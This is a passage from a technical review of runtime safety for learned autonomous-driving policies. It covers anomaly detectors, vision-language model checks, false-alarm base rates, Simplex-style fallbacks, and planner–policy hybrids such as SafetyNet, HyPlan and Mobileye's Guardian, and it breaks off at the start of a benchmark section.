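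A network's features can reveal an unusual scene only if they keep the information that makes it unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could reveal pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs. Similarly, a driving policy might detect a cyclist in a traffic circle but discard the cyclist's direction of travel, so a cyclist riding the wrong way would look familiar. Features from a network with broader training may help. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) finds that, in simulated scenes, features from general-purpose vision models can detect anomalies about as well as the language model GPT-4o.

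*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested feature distance on VAD, a camera-based driving policy. A planned path counted as a failure if it was more than 2 meters from the human driver's path on average, or caused a collision that the human had avoided. Novelty in the camera features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.500, and novelty in VAD's overhead view of the scene with 0.526. A small model that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.900. Adding VAD's internal planning features did not improve its score.

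That score is less impressive than it looks, because differences in speed account for much of the distance between the planned path and the human's path. Predictions of whether the planned path would come within a meter of another road user reached an AUROC of at most about 0.7.

Monitors trained directly on a policy's failures can give the car some warning. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, recorded three policies driving simulated routes. For each one, they trained a small model to predict from the policy's internal features whether the car would crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. With false alarms limited to 5% of ordinary moments, or about three minutes per hour, the monitors gave advance warning of 50% to 73% of failures, depending on the policy.

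The monitors gave an average warning of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. For the failures they caught, this works out to about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 14 to 17 meters. That is too short a distance for the gentle 2.5 m/s² braking in the fallen-tree example, which takes 25 meters, but enough for an emergency stop at 8 m/s², which takes about 11.

Liang and colleagues chose these alarm thresholds using the test routes themselves. With thresholds fixed in advance, the monitor caught only 44% of one policy's failures. On 20 further routes from another benchmark, the monitors caught 50% to 68%. These routes were in the same simulator, so the results do not show whether a monitor that learns from known failures can predict new kinds of failure.

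### Language models that check the scene

Language models can bring in knowledge from outside the driving data. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) uses simulation to recreate two mistakes that Tesla cars made, one involving a truck carrying traffic lights and the other a stop sign on a billboard. The language model recognized that the lights on the truck were cargo, and it classified ordinary lights and stop signs as normal. Because language models are slow, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) pairs one with a faster detector.

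Newer systems use *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 off-the-shelf models on photographs of real roads. The best one found 82% of the anomalies, and the models took between 2.6 and 28.7 seconds to respond. The researchers then trained a small open model to detect anomalies. On 1,020 photographs, half of them anomalous, it found 90.8% of the anomalies and took 0.08 seconds per image. Its accuracy of 93.8% implies a false alarm rate of about 3%.

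Results on video are weaker. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vision-language model that checks the scene once or twice a second and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. On clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, it caught 77.3% of hazards in about half a second, but it raised an alarm in 47% of normal clips. Compressing the model to four bits per parameter cut the share of video hazards it caught to 10.6%, although on still images this had worked about as well as milder compression. Developers would therefore have to test the exact version that runs in the car.

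An odd scene doesn't call for intervention if the policy still acts correctly, as when it drives past a stop sign on a billboard. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model the start of a clip and had it predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. They compared the prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77.3% of wrong actions with 12% false alarms, while a model that judged the whole clip in one step caught 53.6% with 7% false alarms. A closely related version had a median response time of 46.9 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car. The method also needs to observe the car's action, so in this form it detects a mistake only after the car has begun to make it.

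### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 seconds of driving (about 28 hours) are unfamiliar. A detector that checks the scene once a second, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, would catch 9.9 of those 10 seconds on average, but it would also raise an alarm in 1% of the other 99,990. That is about 1,000 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds.

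The table applies the same calculation to the published detectors, assuming that their test results would hold at one check per second and that 10 seconds contain the kind of anomaly each one is designed to detect.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | True alarms per 100,000 s | False alarms per 100,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, photographs | 90.8% | 3.2% | 9.1 | 3,200 |
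| Adejumo and colleagues, generated clips | 77.3% | 12% | 7.7 | 12,000 |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77.3% | 47% | 7.7 | 47,000 |

Alarms look more reliable in tests that contain many anomalies than they would in driving, where anomalies are rare. Runwal and colleagues aimed for at least 80% of alarms to be correct, and their system reached 82.8% on still images. However, 79% of those images showed damaged roads, so a detector that flagged every image would have been right 79% of the time. If only 10 in 100,000 seconds of driving were unfamiliar, a detector that caught 90% of them could meet the target only if it raised a false alarm in no more than about one in 44,000 familiar seconds.

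Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several detections in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred 1% of the time, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But whatever confuses the detector usually stays in view for several seconds, so false alarms tend to follow one another. In one of Adejumo and colleagues' tests, half of the errors came from scenes with a single type of road mural.

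The harm from a false alarm depends on what the fallback does. A car that stopped at every alarm would be unusable. If a planner takes over instead, it drives for about 1,000 familiar seconds and 10 unfamiliar ones. The handovers are worthwhile only if the planner's advantage over the learned policy in an unfamiliar second is more than 100 times its disadvantage in a familiar one. If it has no disadvantage in familiar traffic, false alarms do no harm, but then the car could run the planner all the time and would not need a trigger. Running it all the time may be practical, since the fastest planners in the previous section take less than 100 milliseconds per decision.

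### Checking the outcome of the policy's action

Alternatively, the car can simulate the policy's proposed action, whether or not the scene is familiar, and intervene only if the predicted result is bad. The simplest version is a *verifier*, which rejects a proposed path if the forward model predicts that it is unsafe. Other versions can also search for a better action.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for highway driving with a modified Monte Carlo tree search. The candidates are the policy's own action and a set of evasive actions that combine braking, coasting or light acceleration with staying in lane or moving sideways. On reaching a new situation, the search first simulates what happens if the policy stays in control. It then selects actions to simulate by this formula:

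score(a) = Q(a) + C × √(ln N / n(a)) + δ(a)

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary tree search. The last, δ(a), is 1 for the policy's action and 0 for the others, so the search evaluates the policy thoroughly before it turns to alternatives. When the search ends, the car takes the action with the highest Q(a) + δ(a). It therefore departs from the policy only if another action's estimated value is more than 1 point higher.

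The size of this threshold depends on the scoring. Each step lasts 0.75 seconds and earns 5 points if the car has not collided. The search looks 12 steps ahead and discounts the points by 5% per step, so nine seconds of driving without a collision earns about 46 points. A collision in the fourth step, about three seconds ahead, would reduce that total by 32 points, so a 3% chance of one is enough to trigger an intervention if a completely safe alternative exists. A collision in the last step would reduce the total by only 2.8 points, so its probability would have to exceed 35%. The safeguard therefore intervenes at a lower probability for near collisions than for distant ones, which the policy may still avoid.

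The researchers ran 15,000 simulations, each lasting up to 30 seconds, in deliberately aggressive traffic. When the policy could change lanes, there were 78 collisions with the tree-search safeguard and 106 with a safeguard that assumed the worst about other drivers. The tree search also intervened about half as often, 80.5 times per 1,000 kilometers (roughly once every 12 minutes) compared with 167.7.

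These results do not show how the safeguard would handle a learned policy in an unfamiliar situation. Both policies in the study were hand-written driving formulas. The simulated drivers followed the same kind of model that the search used to predict them, so its predictions were unusually accurate. The safeguard could intervene only when the car was too close to the vehicle ahead. This rule limits unnecessary interventions on a highway, but would keep the safeguard inactive if the only danger were a cyclist approaching from the side.

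*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) applies an outcome check to three learned policies. Its system simulates the policy's path for three seconds and looks for collisions and missed stop signals. To reduce false alarms, it counts a predicted collision only if its predicted time is not getting later, and takes over only after enough recent checks have found a hazard. A rule-based planner then steers around obstacles and controls the speed until the policy's proposals have been safe for some time. The system also takes over if the car has stalled for no apparent reason, which a collision check alone would treat as safe. In simulation, the system prevented 64% of the policies' violations.

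An outcome check only partly avoids the base-rate problem, because dangerous proposals are also rare and the forward model sometimes predicts collisions that would not happen. But an odd scene alone no longer triggers an intervention. In Cao and colleagues' design, a mistaken prediction also has little effect unless the search finds an alternative that looks clearly better.

### Blind spots in the forward model

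An outcome check can detect only the dangers that its forward model predicts. Wang and colleagues assume that pedestrians keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, so their system would not predict a child turning and running into the road. They enlarge the predicted outlines of road users to allow for errors, but this covers only small deviations.

The check is also limited because it looks only three seconds ahead. If the policy chose to pass the fallen tree, the collision with the oncoming car would be about 5.5 seconds away, and the check would not detect the collision until 2.5 seconds had passed. By then, the car would be 15 meters from the tree and would have to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, twice the rate in the original example.

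A check that relies on the policy's own predictions is especially vulnerable to error. Liang and colleagues adapted two monitors that judge a planned path by how it would fare if other road users behaved differently. Their AUROCs for predicting failures of a policy called UniAD were 0.506 and 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Simulating consequences therefore does not guarantee a useful warning, though better versions of these monitors might do well, since the researchers were comparing them with their own method.

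A car can at least test its forward model as it drives. For example, it can use the model to predict where a cyclist will be in one second, then compare the prediction with the cyclist's actual position. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) try to detect when prediction errors begin to follow a different pattern. Both papers measure the delay before an alarm and the average time between false alarms. Making false alarms rarer increases the delay.

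Making false alarms rarer can increase the detection delay only modestly. A result by the statistician Gary Lorden implies that, when successive errors are independent, the best achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. At 10 checks a second, going from one false alarm every 100 seconds to one every 100,000 would roughly double the delay. However, errors in real traffic are not independent, and the method can react only after some bad predictions.

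Another approach is to avoid situations where the forward model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats states where a learned model is too uncertain as failures, so the safety filter steers away from them. This depends on the model's uncertainty being high when its predictions are wrong, so confident mistakes remain a problem.

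The scoring can also be wrong, as with the police officer who waves traffic through a red light. A forward model may correctly predict that the car can drive over a fire hose, which looks like flat debris, but the car should stop if firefighters are using it. A vision-language model could recognize the problem, but Adejumo and colleagues' method was weakest at catching cases like this, where the car fails to react to a real hazard. In the version whose results they broke down, it caught 19 of 40 such failures, compared with 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions to harmless things.

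## How can the learned policy and the planner be combined?

A trigger determines when a car should stop relying on its learned policy. Designers must also decide which program should drive next and how much influence the policy should keep. Published designs fall roughly into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Source of the proposed action | Check | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a trusted layer behind it | Learned policy | Separate safety check | Fallback, if the check fails |
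| Competing proposals | Policy and planner | Common scoring function | Highest score |
| Learning inside the search | Planner, guided by a learned model | Simulation with the forward model | Planner |
| Choice among policies | Several learned policies | Simulation of each policy | Planner |

Only the first arrangement keeps a method in reserve. The other three run the comparison all the time, which takes more computation but requires no separate trigger.

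### A trusted layer behind the policy

The first arrangement is older than learned driving. In the *Simplex architecture*, a high-performance controller that engineers cannot prove safe runs the system most of the time, and a monitor switches to a simpler, proven controller when necessary. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers and update control software on running systems. The wider field, *runtime assurance*, includes an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The system's fallback is a single predefined maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

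The basic rule is to switch to the fallback before the car leaves the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states *recoverable*. If the fallback takes over in a recoverable state, every later state will also be recoverable. Because the monitor checks the state only at intervals, it needs a margin that covers how far the state could change between checks.

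At the fallen tree from the earlier example, suppose the fallback can only brake at 2.5 m/s², after a half-second delay. A car at speed v and distance d from the tree is in a recoverable state if

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/(2 × 2.5)

At 10 m/s, the car needs 25 meters to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the policy might accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the car could be 1 meter closer by the next check and traveling at 10.2 m/s, which requires 25.9 meters. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 27 meters. With a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s², it could switch at about 13 meters.

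A more capable fallback thus lets the policy drive for longer. A lookahead planner that can also steer around the tree can recover from more states than one that can only brake. But the Simplex guarantee depends on a proof that the fallback works, which is much harder to produce for a planner that must predict what other drivers will do.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a system that stores the last path it verified as safe and can return to that path at any time, so the program that generates new paths does not have to be proven safe. A car could store a plan to stop in its lane and replace it only when the planner finds a better plan that passes the safety check. The stored plan may still become unsafe if the predictions behind it turn out to be wrong, for example if a cyclist unexpectedly swerves in front of the car.

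### SafetyNet in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, describe a system of this type that drove a real car. Its policy learned by imitation from 300 hours of human driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. Other software detects and tracks road users, so the policy receives their positions rather than camera images, along with a map, the state of the traffic lights and the route.

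The fallback layer checks every path the policy proposes. The path must be physically drivable, with acceleration, curvature and jerk inside limits that the team set from vehicle tests. It must be legal, which rules out running a red light, ignoring right of way or leaving the road. It must also stay far enough from the positions that a prediction module forecasts for other road users.

The car follows any path that passes. If a path fails, the layer generates alternatives that stay aligned with the lane and hold a speed, hold a distance to the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and chooses the safe one closest to the policy's path:

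chosen path = the safe candidate τᵢ with the smallest ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖

Here τ̄ is the policy's path. The method chooses the safe candidate closest to τ̄, whereas a lookahead planner would choose the candidate with the best predicted outcome. Staying close to the policy makes sense when the policy is nearly right, as when it cuts a corner slightly, but less sense when it has misjudged the whole situation. If the policy proposed to pass the fallen tree at full speed in front of an oncoming car, the closest safe candidate would probably be the one that brakes latest.

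The researchers tested the system in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving. Other road users in the simulations could speed up or slow down in response to the car but could not change their paths.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Policy alone | Policy with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
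| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A collision here means coming within 5 centimeters of a road user, obstacle or road boundary. Driving counts as passive when the car has fallen behind the human driver's position and is more than 5 m/s slower than the human was. The layer prevented 95% of collisions, but the car still had one about every 220 miles.

Without the fallback layer, more training data reduced the policy's collisions only slowly. Adding the layer brought collisions close to zero, even for policies trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers can safely deploy immature policies this way. These results also mean that the layer provided much of the system's safety.

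The system drove more than 150 miles on public roads in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated collision rate, a car would average 0.7 collisions in 150 miles, so the road test was too short to confirm the improvement. Niendorf and Agon (2021) report in a blog post, *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, that the learned policy became the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

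The policy's mistakes were mostly ordinary. It cut corners, treated large vehicles as car-sized, and sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. SafetyNet is therefore good evidence that a simple layer can correct a policy's errors in everyday traffic, but weak evidence about unfamiliar situations.

### Checks at Waymo and Mobileye

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, also checks the output of its learned driver. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths a generative model produces. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is itself AI-based and checks every path against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

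Neither post explains what drives the car after the layer rejects a path. The car might take another path from the same model, switch to a planner or stop, and these would lead to very different behavior at the fallen tree. The posts also give no figure for how often rejections happen.

It is also unclear how independent the check is. The 2026 post calls the layer independent, but the 2025 post describes a single component, the World Decoder, that both generates the car's paths and produces signals for validating them. If that component misread an unfamiliar scene, it might produce both a bad path and misleading signals.

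Waymo uses a vision-language model to interpret scenes with an unfamiliar meaning. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it are clear, and the model can prompt the self-driving car to turn around or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so they only supply hints to the driving software.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo uses a layered design because the pure end-to-end systems it tried did not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has the experience to judge this, but neither the interview nor the posts include test results. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards end-to-end driving, and points out that the standards Waymo favors also benefit a company with its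 long head start.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published a design in which a Primary system proposes a path, a Guardian checks whether the path is valid, and a Fallback system supplies another path if it is not. Both the Primary and the Fallback are full self-driving systems. Mobileye developed this design because majority voting fails when three systems can give three different answers, such as going left, going right and going straight ahead.

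Mobileye also gives a theorem about the design. Suppose that each of the three systems fails with a probability of at most ε, and that the failures are independent. The combined system then goes wrong only if at least two of the three do:

- The Primary proposes a bad path and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Guardian correctly rejects the Primary's path, but the Fallback's path is also bad.
- The Guardian wrongly rejects a good path, and the Fallback's path is bad.

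Each combination has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combined system fails at most three times in a million.

This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If one in ten of the Primary's failures had a cause that also made the Guardian fail, these shared failures alone would occur 100 times in a million cases, more than 30 times the bound for independent failures. Unfamiliar situations are a likely source of shared failures, because a scene missing from one system's training data may be missing from the others' too. Mobileye keeps its camera system separate from its radar and lidar system to make failures more independent, but it does not give a measured rate of shared failures.

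Mobileye's safety rules also avoid the usual forward model. The company considers the prediction of human behavior "unwieldy", so its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model assumes the worst case and calculates what distances the car must keep. The worst case needs limits, because on a residential street with parked cars on both sides, a car that allowed for a child on a fast electric bike darting out at any moment would have to crawl. Mobileye therefore sets explicit assumptions about what is reasonable and lets regulators choose them. These published assumptions are easier to inspect than a prediction, but the car may still be unprepared for a road user who violates them.

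### Scoring competing proposals

A car can also generate paths from several sources and compare them before anything goes wrong. Nvidia supplies such a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which an end-to-end learned model does the core driving and a "classical" safety system runs in parallel. Nvidia's announcement does not explain how the car chooses between them. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports that, according to Nvidia's Sarah Tariq, the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the learned model's. The system is driver assistance, so a human must supervise it and is the last fallback.

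Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, gives a fuller account of the trucks that Aurora is developing. Many times a second, the software proposes a broad set of possible paths, ranks them and follows the best one. It leaves out paths that a truck could not physically drive. The ranking comes mainly from expert human driving. In the model on which Bagnell bases it, the probability that an expert would choose a path grows exponentially with the path's reward:

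P(path | scene) ∝ exp(reward(path, scene))

A path with 2 more points of reward than another is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable. Training adjusts the reward function to make the paths that experts drove as probable as possible.

A reward function learned this way has the same weakness in unfamiliar scenes as an imitating policy. Aurora therefore adds hand-written rules, which it calls invariants. Bagnell explains that many of them cover very rare situations where learned AI is weakest, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate or drivers who run red lights.

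Russell's objection to hand-written rules applies only partly to Aurora's invariants. An invariant such as staying on the roadway restricts the outcome in every situation, whereas a rule that maps a situation to an action covers only that situation. But a fixed restriction can also be wrong. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives stopping at red lights as an example of a hard rule, and neither post explains what the truck should do when a police officer waves it through one.

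In these designs, the scoring function determines which path the car takes, so a planner that finds the right path does not help if the policy's path scores higher. A score based on resemblance to human driving would favor the policy, which learned to imitate humans. Scoring paths by their simulated outcomes makes the planner's path more likely to be chosen in an unfamiliar scene.

There may also be no good proposal. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the company Nuro in which the car normally chooses among proposals with an acceptable estimated risk. If every proposal is too risky, a separate recovery policy takes over.

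### Learning inside the search

In the third arrangement, the planner always makes the decision and a learned model helps it search. In *HyPlan*, for example, the planner searches deeper when the learned model's confidence is lower.

HyPlan first predicts where other road users will go, then plans a path around them. The path determines the steering, and a POMDP planner chooses whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. The planner builds a tree of beliefs about the situation and estimates each belief's value, the total future reward, which includes large penalties for collisions and near misses.

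For each belief b, the planner uses an upper estimate U(b) and a lower estimate L(b) of its value. When the two are close, more search would add little, so the planner stops exploring that branch. The upper estimate comes from a neural network that learned from the planner's own experience in training. HyPlan runs the network ten times with Monte Carlo dropout and averages the results. It also computes a confidence φ between 0 and 1, which is higher when the ten results vary less. HyPlan then corrects the estimate and the confidence using the network's errors on a separate set of scenes.

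The lower estimate combines the network's value with a simple pessimistic one, L₀(b), which assumes that the car and a road user on a collision course will keep going until they collide:

L(b) = (1 − φ) × L₀(b) + φ × U(b)

Subtracting this from U(b) shows how confidence controls the search:

U(b) − L(b) = (1 − φ) × [U(b) − L₀(b)]

Suppose the network's estimate is 20 and the pessimistic estimate is −80. At a confidence of 0.95, the gap is only 5 and the planner may stop searching, but at 0.2 the gap is 80 and it continues. The policy's knowledge thus loses influence gradually as the situation becomes less familiar, with no abrupt switch from the policy to the planner.

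The researchers tested HyPlan on a benchmark of about 23,000 simulated scenes in which a pedestrian crosses the road, sometimes from behind a parked car. The scenes are variations on nine types of situation that a German accident study identified as especially critical, so crash rates are far higher than in normal driving. The researchers used a quarter of the scenes for training, a quarter for calibration and half for testing.

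| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without learning | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Learned policy alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| LEADER, another hybrid | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses, though only slightly fewer crashes than LEADER. It also drove the most cautiously and took 57% longer than the policy alone to reach its goal. On average it examined 16 beliefs per decision, compared with 543 for the planner without learning.

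Lookahead without learning did worse than the learned policy. A car that switched to such a planner at every false alarm would become less safe in familiar traffic.

The researchers also tested versions of HyPlan with parts removed. The safest version searched without stopping early, but it was also the slowest. The least safe version did not correct the network's confidence, so the network was overconfident and the planner stopped searching too soon. Unfamiliar scenes could cause the same problem, but the test did not measure that risk because the training and test scenes came from the same nine types.

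*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at Mercedes-Benz, uses learning to suggest paths instead of values. One network proposes three paths, and a Monte Carlo tree search tries variations on each. A second network predicts how other road users would respond to each proposal. The search penalizes likely collisions and departures from the proposed path, and scores each path by its worst moment.

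In 200 simulated nuPlan scenarios where other vehicles reacted to the car, the reported collision rates correspond to 12 collisions for the proposal network alone, 3 for PDM-Closed and 1 for HYPE. These counts are small, but the improvement over the network alone is large. Planning took about 0.66 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 6.6 meters. Yu and colleagues expect that better engineering could reduce the planning time considerably.

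HYPE would make a poor fallback for its own proposal network because its search changes the proposed acceleration by only about 0.5 m/s² in either direction. If all three proposals had the car pass the fallen tree at a constant 10 m/s, the search could slow it by only about 1.5 m/s within its three-second horizon. That is enough to improve a sensible plan but not to replace a wrong one. HyPlan's planner has more freedom because it can always choose to slow the car, regardless of what the network proposes.

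### Choosing among learned policies

In the fourth arrangement, the planner simulates what would happen under each of several policies and gives control to the one with the best predicted outcome. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, from Renault and the French research institute EURECOM, tried this in a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic (*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, 2022).

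They trained two policies. The first learned to cross as fast as possible without a collision. The second had the same task but also received a penalty for behaving like the first:

penalty = 3/(M + 0.1)

M measures how different the two policies' speeds are. The penalty for identical behavior is 30 points, six times the penalty for a collision, so training strongly pushed the second policy to find another way across, and it learned to drive more slowly.

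During training, all the oncoming drivers were aggressive and ignored the car. In the test, each driver could be aggressive or cooperative, and cooperative drivers slowed down when the car approached. The planner did not know each driver's type, so it simulated both policies with many possible combinations of types, discarded types that did not match the speeds it observed, and chose the policy with fewer predicted collisions.

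| Controller | Success rate | Average score when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 49.6% | −1.20 |
| Cautious policy alone | 95.4% | −1.47 |
| Planner choosing between them | 100% | −1.24 |

Each step of the simulation subtracts 0.1 points, so the planner's choices took barely longer than the fast policy's. More polite drivers made the road more dangerous for the fast policy, because it had learned to act as if nobody would slow down.

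The policies did not cover this situation, but the planner's forward model already included both kinds of driver, so the planner only had to infer which kind was present. If an oncoming driver had done something neither kind would do, the simulations would have been wrong for both policies. In addition, the planner can only choose between behaviors that the policies have learned.

### Taking over in time

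Any design that switches control from one method to another can switch too late. The monitors that Liang and colleagues trained gave about 1.5 seconds of warning before the failures they caught. If a planner takes 0.66 seconds to produce its first path and the brakes take half a second to act, the car has about 0.3 seconds left to slow down, or about 0.8 seconds if the planner is as fast as HyPlan.

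The planner can avoid this delay by running in the background, so a recent plan is ready when the monitor switches to it. The car then needs enough computing power to run both methods at once. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes another solution, in which the system checks new commands as it runs and uses a stored safe plan if time runs out.

### Switching back and forth

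Handing control back to the learned policy is also difficult. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. With that design, a car that switched at every false alarm would soon be driving with its fallback all the time.

If the car returns to the policy as soon as the danger has passed, it may start *chattering*, or switching rapidly between the policy and the fallback. In the fallen tree example, the policy drives forward until the monitor intervenes at 27 meters. The fallback brakes, and at the lower speed the car needs less room to stop, so the monitor classifies the situation as safe. The policy takes over and accelerates, and the monitor intervenes again. The car may never hit the tree, but it lurches forward in a way that passengers and following drivers cannot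 predict.

It helps to require a larger safety margin for returning to the policy than for leaving it. For example, the monitor could switch to the fallback when the car has less than 2 meters to spare, and switch back only when it has more than 10. ARGUS, the outcome check from the previous section, switches back only after the policy's proposals have been safe for some time. Phan and colleagues also retrain the policy while the system is running, to make it less likely to repeat the mistake. They demonstrated this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. On a public road, the car would then be driving with software that nobody had tested in its current form.

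Designs without a fallback can also switch back and forth between plans. If a planner rates passing the tree and stopping behind it almost equally, small changes in its predictions can reverse the choice from one cycle to the next. A small bonus for continuing with the current plan reduces this switching, but it also slows the response when that plan is wrong.

### Inheriting a half-finished maneuver

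A fallback has to start from wherever the policy has left the car. Suppose the policy has begun to pass the fallen tree, and the monitor intervenes after two seconds, when the car is 20 meters from the tree and partly in the opposite lane. If the fallback brakes in a straight line, the car may stop in front of the oncoming vehicle. The car needs to return to its own lane while braking at more than 3.3 m/s², and a fallback that can only follow a lane and stop may not be able to do that.

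In one of SafetyNet's remaining failures in simulation, the last path to pass the checks had brought the car close to the dividing line, and then an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback layer could not restore a comfortable distance between the two vehicles. Each path had passed the layer's checks, but those checks did not limit how close the car could get to the line.

Lecerf and colleagues found that choosing the right moment to switch from the fast policy to the cautious one helped little unless the cautious policy had been trained to take over. In half of the cautious policy's training runs, they started the car in states that the fast policy had reached on its way to the intersection. With this training, the planner succeeded in all cases, compared with 89.0% without it and 88.5% for the cautious policy alone.

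A lookahead planner has an advantage here because it plans from the car's current state and does not need training data that begin mid-maneuver. It still needs suitable candidates, and the 15 proposals of PDM-Closed would be a poor choice for a car already in the opposite lane.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) tries to soften the transition by blending the two controllers:

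control = W₁ × policy's control + W₂ × fallback's control

Ordinary Simplex switches control entirely from the policy to the fallback, whereas blending combines their commands using weights that change with the situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* notes that such blends are difficult to certify formally. Blending can smooth a change of speed, but it is dangerous when the two methods have chosen different maneuvers. If the policy steers left around a tree and the fallback brakes to stop before reaching it, averaging their commands can drive the car into the tree.

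## Does lookahead improve driving in unfamiliar situations?

The best evidence comes from closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Researchers have run many of the same planners on two benchmarks in the nuPlan simulator, one consisting mostly of everyday driving and the other of unusual scenes. Comparing a planner's results on the two shows how much worse it performs in unfamiliar situations.

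### The nuPlan and interPlan benchmarks

The most widely used nuPlan test, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios that last 15 seconds each. The planner drives one car and the simulator moves all other road users. In non-reactive mode, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does. In reactive mode, other vehicles brake for a car in front of them because they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to set its own speed.

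A planner receives a score from 0 to 100 in each scenario. The score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and time to a possible collision, but a serious violation, such as causing a crash, reduces it to zero. An average of 50 could therefore mean mediocre driving everywhere, or perfect driving in half of the scenarios and crashes in the rest. A replay of the human driver's path scores only 80 in reactive mode, because a recording cannot respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the real traffic. A planner that scores above 80 therefore does not necessarily drive better than a human.

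Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues argue in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) that Val14 is too easy. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes but still scores 92 on it. They examined the 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, such as a car that started off the road. In eight more, other vehicles behaved unrealistically, and in 13 the planner made a basic mistake such as getting stuck at a stop line. In the remaining ten, the simulated pedestrians and merging vehicles did not react to the car.

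The interPlan benchmark adds obstacles, road users or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. Planners train only on ordinary nuPlan recordings, so these scenes are unfamiliar to a learned policy. Most of them are new arrangements of familiar objects, where lookahead should be most likely to help.

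### Mosaic

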